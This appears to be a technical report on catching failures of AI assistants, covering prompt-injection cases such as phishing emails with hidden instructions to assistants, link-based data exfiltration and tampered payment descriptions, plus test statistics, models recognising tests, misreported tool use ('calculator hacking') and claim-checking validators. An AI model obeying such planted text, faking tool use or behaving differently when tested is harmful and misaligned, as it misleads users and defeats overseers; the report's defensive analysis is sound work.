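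The attack worked even after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening links. PromptArmor, a security company, reported the flaw to Atlassian and published it more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

### Demonstrations and crimes

Most published cases are demonstrations by researchers. In June 2026 the security company LayerX got several AI browsers (web browsers with a built-in assistant), including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to leak credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. These demonstrations establish that particular products were vulnerable, but they can't show how often criminals attack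 them.

Criminals have begun trying to manipulate AI assistants through phishing emails, as the security company Barracuda described in October 2026 (summarised by Mascellino, 2026, in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The visible part of each email offers the human recipient a password-protected attachment that leads to malware or stolen credentials. The hidden part is meant to make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Arntz (2026) warns in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that a careful user could ignore the suspicious email, then ask her assistant to summarise her inbox and have the same email recommended to her by a tool she trusts.

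Another of Barracuda's examples is an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who carried out the task could pay the attacker. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was. As Arntz points out, whether such text reaches the model depends on how the assistant's software extracts the email, so sending the email doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed.

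*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a scam web page for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Text on other pages was meant to trigger payments, delete data or promote a phishing site. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are using indirect injection, but knows of no confirmed case in which such text got past a working ad reviewer.

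Google searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages to see how common injections are. Software looked for familiar injection phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the candidates, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial hits were harmless material such as research papers and lessons about prompt injection. The real injections were largely pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, with a few crude efforts at theft or destruction. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This method would miss injections with unfamiliar wording. The snapshots also contain no private email and little social media, so neither Barracuda's emails nor a bank transfer like Blue41's would have shown up.

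The market for attack tools also appears to be new. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (2026) found criminals advertising software, priced from about $150 a month, that produces emails, documents, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and suspects that most criminals have had little reason to switch to them because deceiving people still works well.

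There is also some evidence that simple attacks on strong models now usually fail. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email his assistant, Fiu, and try to extract the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and that chance was above about 0.05%, the probability of 6,000 failures in a row would be below 5%.

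The conditions favoured Fiu, though. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist injection, and it had instructions to guard the file and not to reply to emails, although it could send replies. When it read emails in batches, obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious, so Irarrázaval had it process each one separately. By about the 500th email, Fiu had written in its notes that the emails looked like a coordinated security exercise.

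Irarrázaval came away less worried about prompt injection. Gavish (2026), writing in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* for a company whose assistant reads its customers' mail, maintains that prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone. The bunq case supports Gavish's view. Fiu's attackers had to extract a secret from an agent that was guarding against exactly that request, whereas Blue41 only had to change an answer the assistant was already going to give, which is probably easier.

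### What each attack leaves in the output

A validator checks answers and tool calls, so it helps to sort attacks by the traces they leave there. The same planted email could leave any of these traces, depending on the attacker's goal and the assistant's tools.

| Trace | Example | What a validator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | An abusive limerick about a neighbour | The developer's and the operator's rules |
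| Leaked secret | Credentials from an AI browser | What is secret, and who may see it |
| Link that carries data | Rovo's request to the attacker's site | The full address, which sites to trust, and what private data the assistant has read |
| Unrequested tool call | A payment the user never asked for | What the user asked for, and what that requires |
| Ordinary-looking but false message | The fake identity check at bunq | The facts, from a source the attacker could not write to |

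Forbidden content is usually the easiest to spot, because most of the evidence is in the text. The validator still needs the operator's own rules, because a general filter for harmful content would pass the student's algebra homework, which only the shop's rules forbid. The topic alone can also mislead, because a lesson on recognising phishing uses much the same vocabulary as a phishing email.

Software can search for a known password or for text in the usual format of an access key. A home address is harder to check because it is a correct answer when a customer asks where her own parcel is going and a leak when anyone else asks. The validator therefore needs data on which customer is logged in and whose record the address came from. The system prompt is simpler, because an operator who wants to keep it private can treat any copy as a leak. Barracuda's examples, as Mascellino reports them,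 include an attempt to make a support bot reveal its configuration.

A link that carries data can appear in the answer or only in a tool call. Rovo's link was in a tool call, so a validator that read only the final answer would have found just a list of ticket suggestions. When the link is in the answer, the validator has to check its address, because the visible text may be harmless while the address contains the data. If the link is for an image, the app requests it from that address as soon as it displays the answer, without waiting for a click. If an assistant streams its answer and shows each chunk before checking it, the data may already have been sent by the time the answer fails the check.

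An unrequested tool call may look normal on its own. An accounts assistant routinely pays suppliers, and a payment to an attacker has the same format as any other. To detect it, a validator needs the user's request, to check whether anyone asked for the payment, or the supplier's bank details on file, to compare the account numbers. Vague requests make detection harder. If someone tells an agent to "deal with my inbox", a validator can't determine from the wording alone whether replying to a stranger is part of the task.

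An ordinary-looking false message is the hardest of the five to catch, particularly for validators designed to detect hallucinations. These often check whether the sources support the answer, but here the attacker has written one of the sources. If the assistant tells an employee to change a supplier's payment details, a validator that compares this with the inbox will find an email that supports it. The validator would need to check each fact against the source that has authority over it. For example, it should check a claim about when customers must log in again against the bank's own rules, never against a payment description. Even then, it could miss omissions. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injected assistant might hide particular sources from the user, and a validator can detect this only if it has the material that the assistant left out.

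The extra answer in Howard's quiz was correct, so a validator that checked the algebra would have passed all six solutions. To find the intrusion, it would have needed to compare the answer sheet with the page as the teacher saw it.

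## Why testing before release misses both failures

Before launch, the shop might run 1,000 test conversations with its returns assistant, some with awkward refund questions and some with planted instructions, and find no failures. That result rules out frequent failures, but a failure that occurs once in 5,000 conversations would probably not have appeared.

### What a clean test rules out

If an assistant fails at a rate $p$ and the tests are independent of each other, the probability that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result one time in twenty:

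$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, a side effect's absence from the trial does not mean the drug can't cause it.

If an assistant passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If it then handles a million conversations a day, the test result is compatible with up to 3,000 failures daily. The true number may be much lower, or even zero.

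Small samples rule out very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a policy of letting an AI agent act without approval once a person has approved ten of its actions in a row. Ten successes aren't enough to tell an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a popular test set, has 520 prompts, so a model with a perfect score could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a known failure rate would get a perfect score by chance.

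| True failure rate | Failures per million conversations | Clean result in 520 tests | In 2,100 tests | In 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

### Failures that come in groups

The rule assumes independent tests, but testers often write many prompts from one template, and an assistant that passes one of them will probably pass the others. Kaur's approximate correction divides the number of tests by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If the shop's 1,000 tests came from 100 templates with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 526 independent tests, and the bound would rise from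 0.3% to 0.57%.

Failures in use come in groups too. If a shop employee uploads the wrong refund policy, every customer who asks about refunds that afternoon may get a wrong answer. The average error rate over a year might still look fine, but a bound on that average doesn't rule out many failures in one afternoon.

The tests must also be a random sample of what the assistant will face. Otherwise, the assistant could fail only on a type of question that is very rare in the test and very common in use, so a clean result puts no limit on failures in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This is partly by design, because these tests imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knows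 of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### What changes after release

Real users ask questions differently from testers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and some with any source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the group without them. The gap may have narrowed since then, because the models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Tests with simulated patients also failed to predict the problem, so developers who use a second model to play the customer may miss it too.

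The documents and tools also change. In live service, the Korean financial chatbot more often contradicted its documents or added claims that weren't in them than models did with prepared passages, perhaps partly because of retrieval.

Even a realistic test can greatly underestimate how often a model fails in use, as OpenAI found. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the failure rates in these replies with those in live conversations after release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Differences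 between the test software and the live product seem to explain most of the largest prediction errors, including this one.

Conversations also run longer than a typical one-question test, and the HalluHard results show hallucination increasing over successive turns in the fields that require citations. The model itself also changes. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which ChatGPT misstated or invented tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. A shop that rents its model could see changes like these without altering anything itself.

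Failure rates change even between model updates. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category of failure, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during those periods, so changes in what users asked can't account for all of the variation.

The same prompt can produce different answers even if nothing else changes. Software usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the answer should repeat exactly, but in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses did so. The computer processes requests in batches, and a different batch can alter the arithmetic just enough to change one token, after which the rest of the answer diverges. The verdict on whether the model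 had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall scores, so individual users can be treated differently even when the average is stable.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least three samples of each. Broadwater (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that models with similar scores on a brief test could have substantially different failure rates when asked the same questions many times. Broadwater cautions that repeated answers may not be fully independent, which would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

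Models can also recognise many tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate its failures, though this result doesn't prove that models do so.

### Attackers do not draw at random

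Suppose one message in ten million makes the returns assistant send a refund to the wrong account. A thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it, and at a million conversations a day, an ordinary customer would send it by chance about once every ten days. An attacker who finds that message can send it every time. The 3/n rule limits only how often randomly drawn conversations fail, so it can't be used to estimate how often this attacker succeeds.

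The rule also fails when the shop hires an expert to attack the assistant. Kaur counts a hundred attempts as one trial if the expert bases each on the response to the last, because the attempts then depend on each other. To interpret her failure to break in, the shop would need to know how often the same procedure succeeds against a model with a known weakness, and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the first rate, although they often have a suitable model to measure it on.

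Many tests of defences avoid this difficulty by replaying a fixed list of known attacks, which an adaptive attacker has no reason to stick to. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere defeated twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although near-zero attack success had originally been reported for most of them.

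Tests that allow more attempts also find more failures. *The Prompt Injection Problem* (manveerc) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 operating a computer with all safeguards on. Attacks succeeded 8% of the time with one attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

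### Which channels a test covers

The result of an indirect injection test also depends on where the testers plant their text. According to manveerc, Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 4.6 in coding environments was 0%.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. It tracks twelve channels through which an agent can read untrusted text, including files, configuration settings, logs and error messages, whereas earlier tests each concentrate on one setting, such as a web browser. The researchers combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks and ran them on 19 models. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, as scored by a judge model.

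The attack success rate ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task. A tester who used only the image task would have concluded that these agents were about eleven times safer than a tester who used only the writing task would have. INFUSE does not give a success rate for each channel, and the tasks also differ in difficulty and in which attacks suit them, so channels alone can't explain the whole range. Nguyen and colleagues examined five high-risk tasks, all of which involved exploring several kinds of material before acting, but they chose those tasks after seeing the results and had no low-risk group for comparison.

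Even without that comparison, there is reason to cover more channels, because a test can't find failures in a channel it leaves out. Testers who planted instructions only in web pages and emails could have missed that bunq's assistant was vulnerable to instructions in a payment description.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful combinations of task and attack with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. They did not replay the attacks that had failed the first time, some of which might have worked in these agents, so the result doesn't give an overall success rate for either product.

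Even a low score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest success rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking the figure as evidence of robustness. The judge model also missed 24 of 60 runs that human annotators marked as successful attacks. That sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the judge probably does better overall. But if a judge did miss 40% of failures, 1,000 apparently clean tests would only put an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%.

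### What better tests can find

Testing before release is still useful for finding common failures. If a model passes all of 299 independent tests, that is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. Kaur's formula shows that passing all of 520 tests raises the odds that the failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14.

Operators can also repeat a test after each update to look for regressions, which are failures that the update introduced or made more common. Large regressions are easy to spot this way, but small ones take far more prompts to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, operators need to test each version with about 3,700 prompts.

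Long, adaptive tests find more failures. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports that one defence had a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277.

Updating tests with live traffic helps predict ordinary failures. When a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, OpenAI's replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for its collection of difficult prompts. They also closely predicted the jump in false statements about tools, at 198 per 100,000 replies against an actual 207. Forecasts from recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for those from a public collection from 2023 and 2024.

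Overall, though, the method was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It was less accurate for "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The method forecast 127 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 322, closer to GPT-5.2's rate of 268. Replayed traffic also contains only attacks that people have already tried.

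Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays. To forecast such rare failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then extrapolate from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer can use such a forecast to anticipate a failure, but not to identify which customer will receive it.

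### What remains for checks at run time

A validator can examine the draft that customer is about to receive and the documents the assistant retrieved for her, so it doesn't need to predict her question. This gives the operator a chance to catch failures too rare to show up in testing, errors from a file that someone changed yesterday, and attacks that nobody had invented at launch.

However, checking every output for rare failures can hold up many good answers. If there were 3,000 failures a day, which a clean test of 1,000 conversations could not rule out, the validator with 80% recall would stop 2,400 of them. Because it wrongly flags 12 of every 90 good answers, it would also hold up about 133,000 good answers a day. The shop would need a validator with far fewer false alarms, or it could check only the outputs that can do the most damage, such as refunds.

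The shop also has to test the validator before relying on it, and the same arithmetic applies. If the validator catches all 50 bad answers in a trial, it could still miss about 6% of such answers in use. The trial also gives no upper bound on what an attacker could get past the validator.

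## Checking an answer against sources and rules

The most direct way to check a draft from the returns assistant is to see whether the documents its software retrieved, the refund policy and the customer's order record, support it.

### One draft, claim by claim

A customer ordered a shirt 45 days ago and dislikes the design. The assistant drafts: "You ordered the shirt 45 days ago, so you can have 75% of the price back. Once you confirm, we'll process the refund." The draft's only error is the percentage, which should be 50% under the policy.

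*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that would first use a language model to split each sentence of an answer into claims. Every claim has to make sense on its own, so "you can have 75% of the price back" becomes "a customer who dislikes an item ordered 45 days ago can have 75% of the price back". The model must keep numbers, dates and words such as "not" and "only", because dropping one can change whether the claim is true. It doesn't see the policy at this stage, so the policy can't influence how it words the claims.

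The validator then looks for evidence in the source documents. These can be long, so it splits them into overlapping chunks. By default, each chunk is 25 sentences long and adjacent chunks share 10 sentences. A judge model compares every claim with every chunk and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or no evidence. Each refund document is short enough to treat as one chunk.

| Claim | Order record | Refund policy | Verdict |
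|---|---|---|---|
| The customer ordered the shirt 45 days ago | Supports | No evidence | Supported |
| A customer who dislikes an item ordered 45 days ago can have 75% of the price back | No evidence | Contradicts (50% from day 31 to day 60) | Contradicted |
| The shop processes the refund once the customer confirms | No evidence | Supports | Supported |

If any chunk contradicts a claim, the provisional verdict is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough for the claim to count as supported. The judge model then checks each claim again against all the documents, because a single chunk can be misleading. For example, the policy in OpenAI's tutorial has separate rules for customers who report damage, and one of them denies a refund if the item turns out to be undamaged. A chunk with only that rule seems to rule out any refund for an undamaged shirt, but the full policy shows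 that the rule doesn't apply to someone who just dislikes the design. The second check can also find support that is spread over several chunks.

Finally, the validator combines the verdicts. It flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted or has no evidence, so this draft fails. The validator can show the operator which sentence is wrong and which line of the policy contradicts it.

Many checkers score each claim instead of giving a verdict, and the operator sets a threshold below which a claim fails. Suppose the three claims score 0.97, 0.08 and 0.94, where 1 means fully supported. With a threshold of 0.5, the 75% claim fails, and so does the draft. If the software averaged the scores instead, the draft would get 0.66 and pass.

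When a single bad claim fails the whole answer, longer answers are more likely to be failed by mistake. A validator that wrongly flags 5% of good claims, independently of one another, will fail 14% of flawless three-claim answers and 46% of flawless twelve-claim answers. Lowering the score a claim needs to pass reduces these false alarms but lets more errors through. Most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, according to *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on cheap models for checking claims, so small adjustments may not change much.

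### Small checkers and large judges

The best *MiniCheck* model has 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small for a language model. GPT-4 wrote some of its training documents so that a fact follows only from two sentences taken together. GPT-4 also wrote versions that leave out one of those sentences and so no longer support the fact. Using both versions trains the model to check for all the evidence a claim needs, not just a passage on the same topic.

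On a collection of ten test sets, the small model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags, so guessing scores 50%. By this measure, both models were wrong about a quarter of the time, so neither was dependable. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. Today's judge models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2024.

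The benefit of splitting answers into claims is less clear than the refund example suggests. *MiniCheck* found no consistent benefit from splitting sentences into smaller claims, which roughly doubled the cost of using GPT-4. Yu and colleagues did find a benefit over checking the whole answer with a single prompt. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, their full method caught 72% of bad answers, compared with 63% for the single prompt, at similar precision. These results are compatible because *MiniCheck* already checked one sentence at a time. Splitting answers into sentences probably helps more than splitting sentences into smaller claims, although Yu and colleagues also added chunking, which could explain part of their gain.

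Another kind of small model marks the faulty words directly. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained a model that reads the documents, question and answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Software then highlights neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 as a single passage. In the refund draft, it should highlight "75%". The larger of their two models has 396 million parameters, and they report a speed of 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for a live chat. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) extends the method to Danish and Icelandic.

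LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 answers in which people marked the hallucinated words. One answer about quartiles (the values that divide data into four equal parts) has the third quartile splitting off the "highest 75%" of the data. The source has "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)", so the error is a wrong combination of words that all appear in the source.

On RAGTruth's own test questions, LettuceDetect flagged 78% of the bad answers with a precision of 80%. GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt flagged 98%, but its precision was only 47%, so more than half of its flags were false alarms. When LettuceDetect had to highlight the exact words at fault, it covered only 54% of the text that people had marked.

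However, RAGTruth's labels were badly incomplete. When annotators rechecked 408 of its test answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues compared several validators on this relabelled subset and on a larger set of 2,675 answers that they relabelled themselves. One of the validators was Vectara's commercial checker, which gives the whole answer one score.

| Validator | Precision, 408 answers | Recall, 408 answers | Precision, 2,675 answers | Recall, 2,675 answers |
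|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 85% | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 81% | 98% | 66% | 99% |
| LettuceDetect | 92% | 23% | 91% | 55% |
| Vectara | 100% | 27% | 89% | 61% |

The 408 answers cover question answering and summarisation. With the original labels, LettuceDetect had caught 75% of bad answers in question answering and 56% in summarisation, so 23% is a steep fall. It probably learned to overlook the same errors as the annotators whose labels it trained on. The results on the larger set may favour validators built on language models, because Yu and colleagues used a language model to choose which labels to review, but the smaller set shows the same pattern. The small checkers are usually right when they flag an answer, so they suit automatic blocking, but a pass from one of them is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

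### Reading the cited source

An assistant that cites web sources needs a further check, because a real reference may not support the claim it is cited for, as the HalluHard results show. Fan and colleagues built a judge for HalluHard that checks both whether the reference exists and whether it supports the claim. For each claim, a language model plans up to five rounds of web search and stops when it has enough evidence. The software downloads the most promising pages and PDFs, cuts them into blocks and keeps up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. A judge model then gives one verdict on the reference and another on the support.

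To test this judge, two postgraduate students independently checked about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took them around ten hours.

| Comparison | Whether the reference exists | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' judge and the students' agreed labels | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| A judge that reads only search snippets and the same labels | 94.0% | 81.8% |
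| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

Reading the full source helps a judge decide whether it supports a claim. In about half of the cases where the full-text judge was right and the snippet judge was wrong, the snippets didn't contain enough of the source. Most of the remaining disagreements were over how strict to be. The full-text judge rejected one genuine reference because the article ran to page 645 and the citation stopped at 644. It also rejected a claim about teaching because the book did not contain the same sample questions, though a person would call the claim a fair paraphrase. In law it was sometimes too lenient. For example, it accepted a broad rule about puns in trademarks that was not in the cited decision.

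An 87.9% agreement rate per claim is less reassuring for a whole answer. If the judge's errors were independent, the chance of judging all the claims in a twelve-claim answer correctly would be

$$0.879^{12} \approx 0.21$$

or about 21%. At the students' rate of 92.5%, it would be 39%. The true figure for the judge is probably higher than 21%, because errors of strictness are likely to cluster in the same answers. An error on one claim also doesn't always change the overall result, since an answer with another bad claim may fail anyway. And with only 120 claims, the 87.9% itself has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

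A separate check on 100 legal claims gave similar results. A person agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content, but was reviewing the judge's decisions rather than labelling the claims from scratch, which tends to increase agreement.

An operator can reasonably let software remove a reference that it can't find after several searches, or have it ask the assistant for another. A verdict that a real source doesn't support a claim is less reliable, so on a legal or medical question a person should probably read the passage before the operator acts on the verdict.

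### Numbers that must come from a tool

Some checks need no judgement about meaning. If the shop's software calculates refunds, a few lines of code can compare the amount in the draft with the amount the calculator returned. If the calculator returns $20 for a $40 shirt and the draft offers $30, the draft fails the check.

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses a simpler version in an assistant that studies whether a new power plant or large load can safely connect to the electricity grid. Questions about how much power a connection point can take go straight to a simulation tool, so the model cannot guess. The software checks any other answer for numbers with no basis in a tool call and adds a warning if it finds any. But the published algorithm gives this check only the answer and a record of whether the model called a tool, without the tool's results. As written, it could catch a number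 the model made up without running a simulation, but not one it copied wrongly from a simulation it did run.

Comparing numbers is harder when the source is ordinary text. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks each name, number and noun phrase in an answer against the best-matching retrieved passage. One of its measures for numbers is the fraction of all values in either the answer or the passage that appear in both. On the refund policy, this measure could miss a correct match or count a false one. "45 days" is consistent with "31 to 60 days" but shares no number with it, while an offer of "30% back" matches the 30 in "within 30 days".

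Jia and colleagues try to expose such accidental matches by changing the evidence slightly and checking whether the support disappears. They remove the best-matching passage, or change capitalization, punctuation, spacing and symbols. Formatting changes would probably not expose the match between "30% back" and "30 days", because they leave the number unchanged. Their method therefore also compares meanings and looks for explicit conflicts, and they use the combined scores to train a single checking model.

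### Translating a policy into logic

A refund policy is a set of rules, and software can apply rules exactly once someone has written them in a formal language. Let $d$ be the number of days since the order and $s$ the percentage of the price that the shop refunds to a customer who dislikes the item. The policy becomes

$$d \le 30 \Rightarrow s = 100, \qquad 31 \le d \le 60 \Rightarrow s = 50, \qquad d > 60 \Rightarrow s = 0$$

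The draft translates to $d = 45$ and $s = 75$. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, proves that the draft contradicts the policy, which requires $s = 50$ on day 45. If the draft had offered 50%, the solver could have proved that the policy allowed no other percentage.

AWS sells this method as Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the operator uploads a policy document, and the service extracts rules and variables from it. The operator reviews them, tests them on sample questions and answers, and attaches a fixed version to the assistant. When the assistant drafts an answer, the service translates the draft into the same variables and reports which rules the draft satisfies or breaks. It can also report an assumption that the draft leaves unstated. For example,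 a draft that offers a half refund without mentioning a date is correct only if the order is between 31 and 60 days old.

This method suits policies in which many conditions interact, such as insurance or mortgage rules, because a solver applies every rule it has, while a judge model can miss an exception. The explanation is also much easier to audit than a score of 0.08. However, the service does not support streaming, works only in US English and adds delay, particularly for policies with many variables. It also runs only in detect mode, so the operator's own software has to act on the findings.

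AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. "Up to" makes this a best case, and neither announcement describes the test behind it. If the 2025 wording means that the service recognises 99% of correct answers, the false-alarm rate is about 1%, but the share of wrong answers it catches is still unknown. The figures in OpenAI's tutorial don't give that share for its validator either.

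The mathematical guarantee covers only the solver's step. A language model translates the policy and each answer into logic, and AWS notes that the accuracy of validation depends on that translation. Suppose a customer writes that she ordered the shirt six weeks ago, and the model records the number of days as $d = 6$ instead of $d = 42$. The solver's reasoning will be valid, but it will wrongly conclude that she is entitled to a full refund.

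Researchers are still working on this step. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) aims to improve the translation of questions and answers into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial assistants, describes Amazon's product as a practical use of this kind of translation. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model instead turns a policy into checking code and writes a proof in the language Lean that the code matches a formal specification. But the model also writes the specification, so the proof doesn't establish that the specification matches the policy.

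The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the policy's variables don't represent. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The service might accept this if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. Similarly, a draft that offered half the price back and a free tote bag could pass the refund rules, because they don't mention bags.

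Even a statement that follows from the policy can mislead. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that people routinely draw conclusions that a sentence doesn't logically imply. For example, "If you confirm today, you'll get half the price back" is true on day 45, but many customers would conclude that tomorrow is too late. Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model look for such misleading conclusions after the logic check, since language models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

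### The Korean detector benchmark

Cho and colleagues, who also reported the Korean field test, built a benchmark to measure how well judge models find unsupported answers. It has 808 samples of financial conversations with retrieved documents, half with a good final answer and half with a bad one. The researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to plant small errors in good answers, for example by changing an interest rate, dropping the word "only" or replacing "credit loan" with "mortgage loan". In other samples, they kept a good answer but swapped its documents for similar ones that didn't support it. They also replaced some answers with refusals. People then reviewed and corrected the planted errors.

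The judge models first classified each answer as hallucinated or not. The researchers ranked the models by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. In a harder version of the task, the models sorted answers into four classes: faithful answers, hallucinations, wrongful refusals and justified refusals.

| Judge model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Justified refusals recognised | Accuracy with four classes |
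|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.860 | 54% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.912 | 0.795 | 0.849 | 60% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.877 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 35% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.850 | 0.533 | 0.655 | 48% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after further training | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 85% | 89.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1, 0.860, but it still missed about one in six bad answers and wrongly flagged about 11% of the good ones. Its precision of 0.883 depends on half the samples being bad. If 5% of a service's answers were bad and the model had the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.28.

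GPT-5 recognised 90% of wrongful refusals but only 35% of justified ones, so it seems to have counted refusing itself as a fault. Several open models had the opposite problem, including Llama 3.3 70B, which recognised 94% of justified refusals and no wrongful ones. An operator wants the assistant to refuse when the documents contain no answer. If a validator rejects "I can't find that in our policy" and the software asks for a new draft, the assistant may make up an answer.

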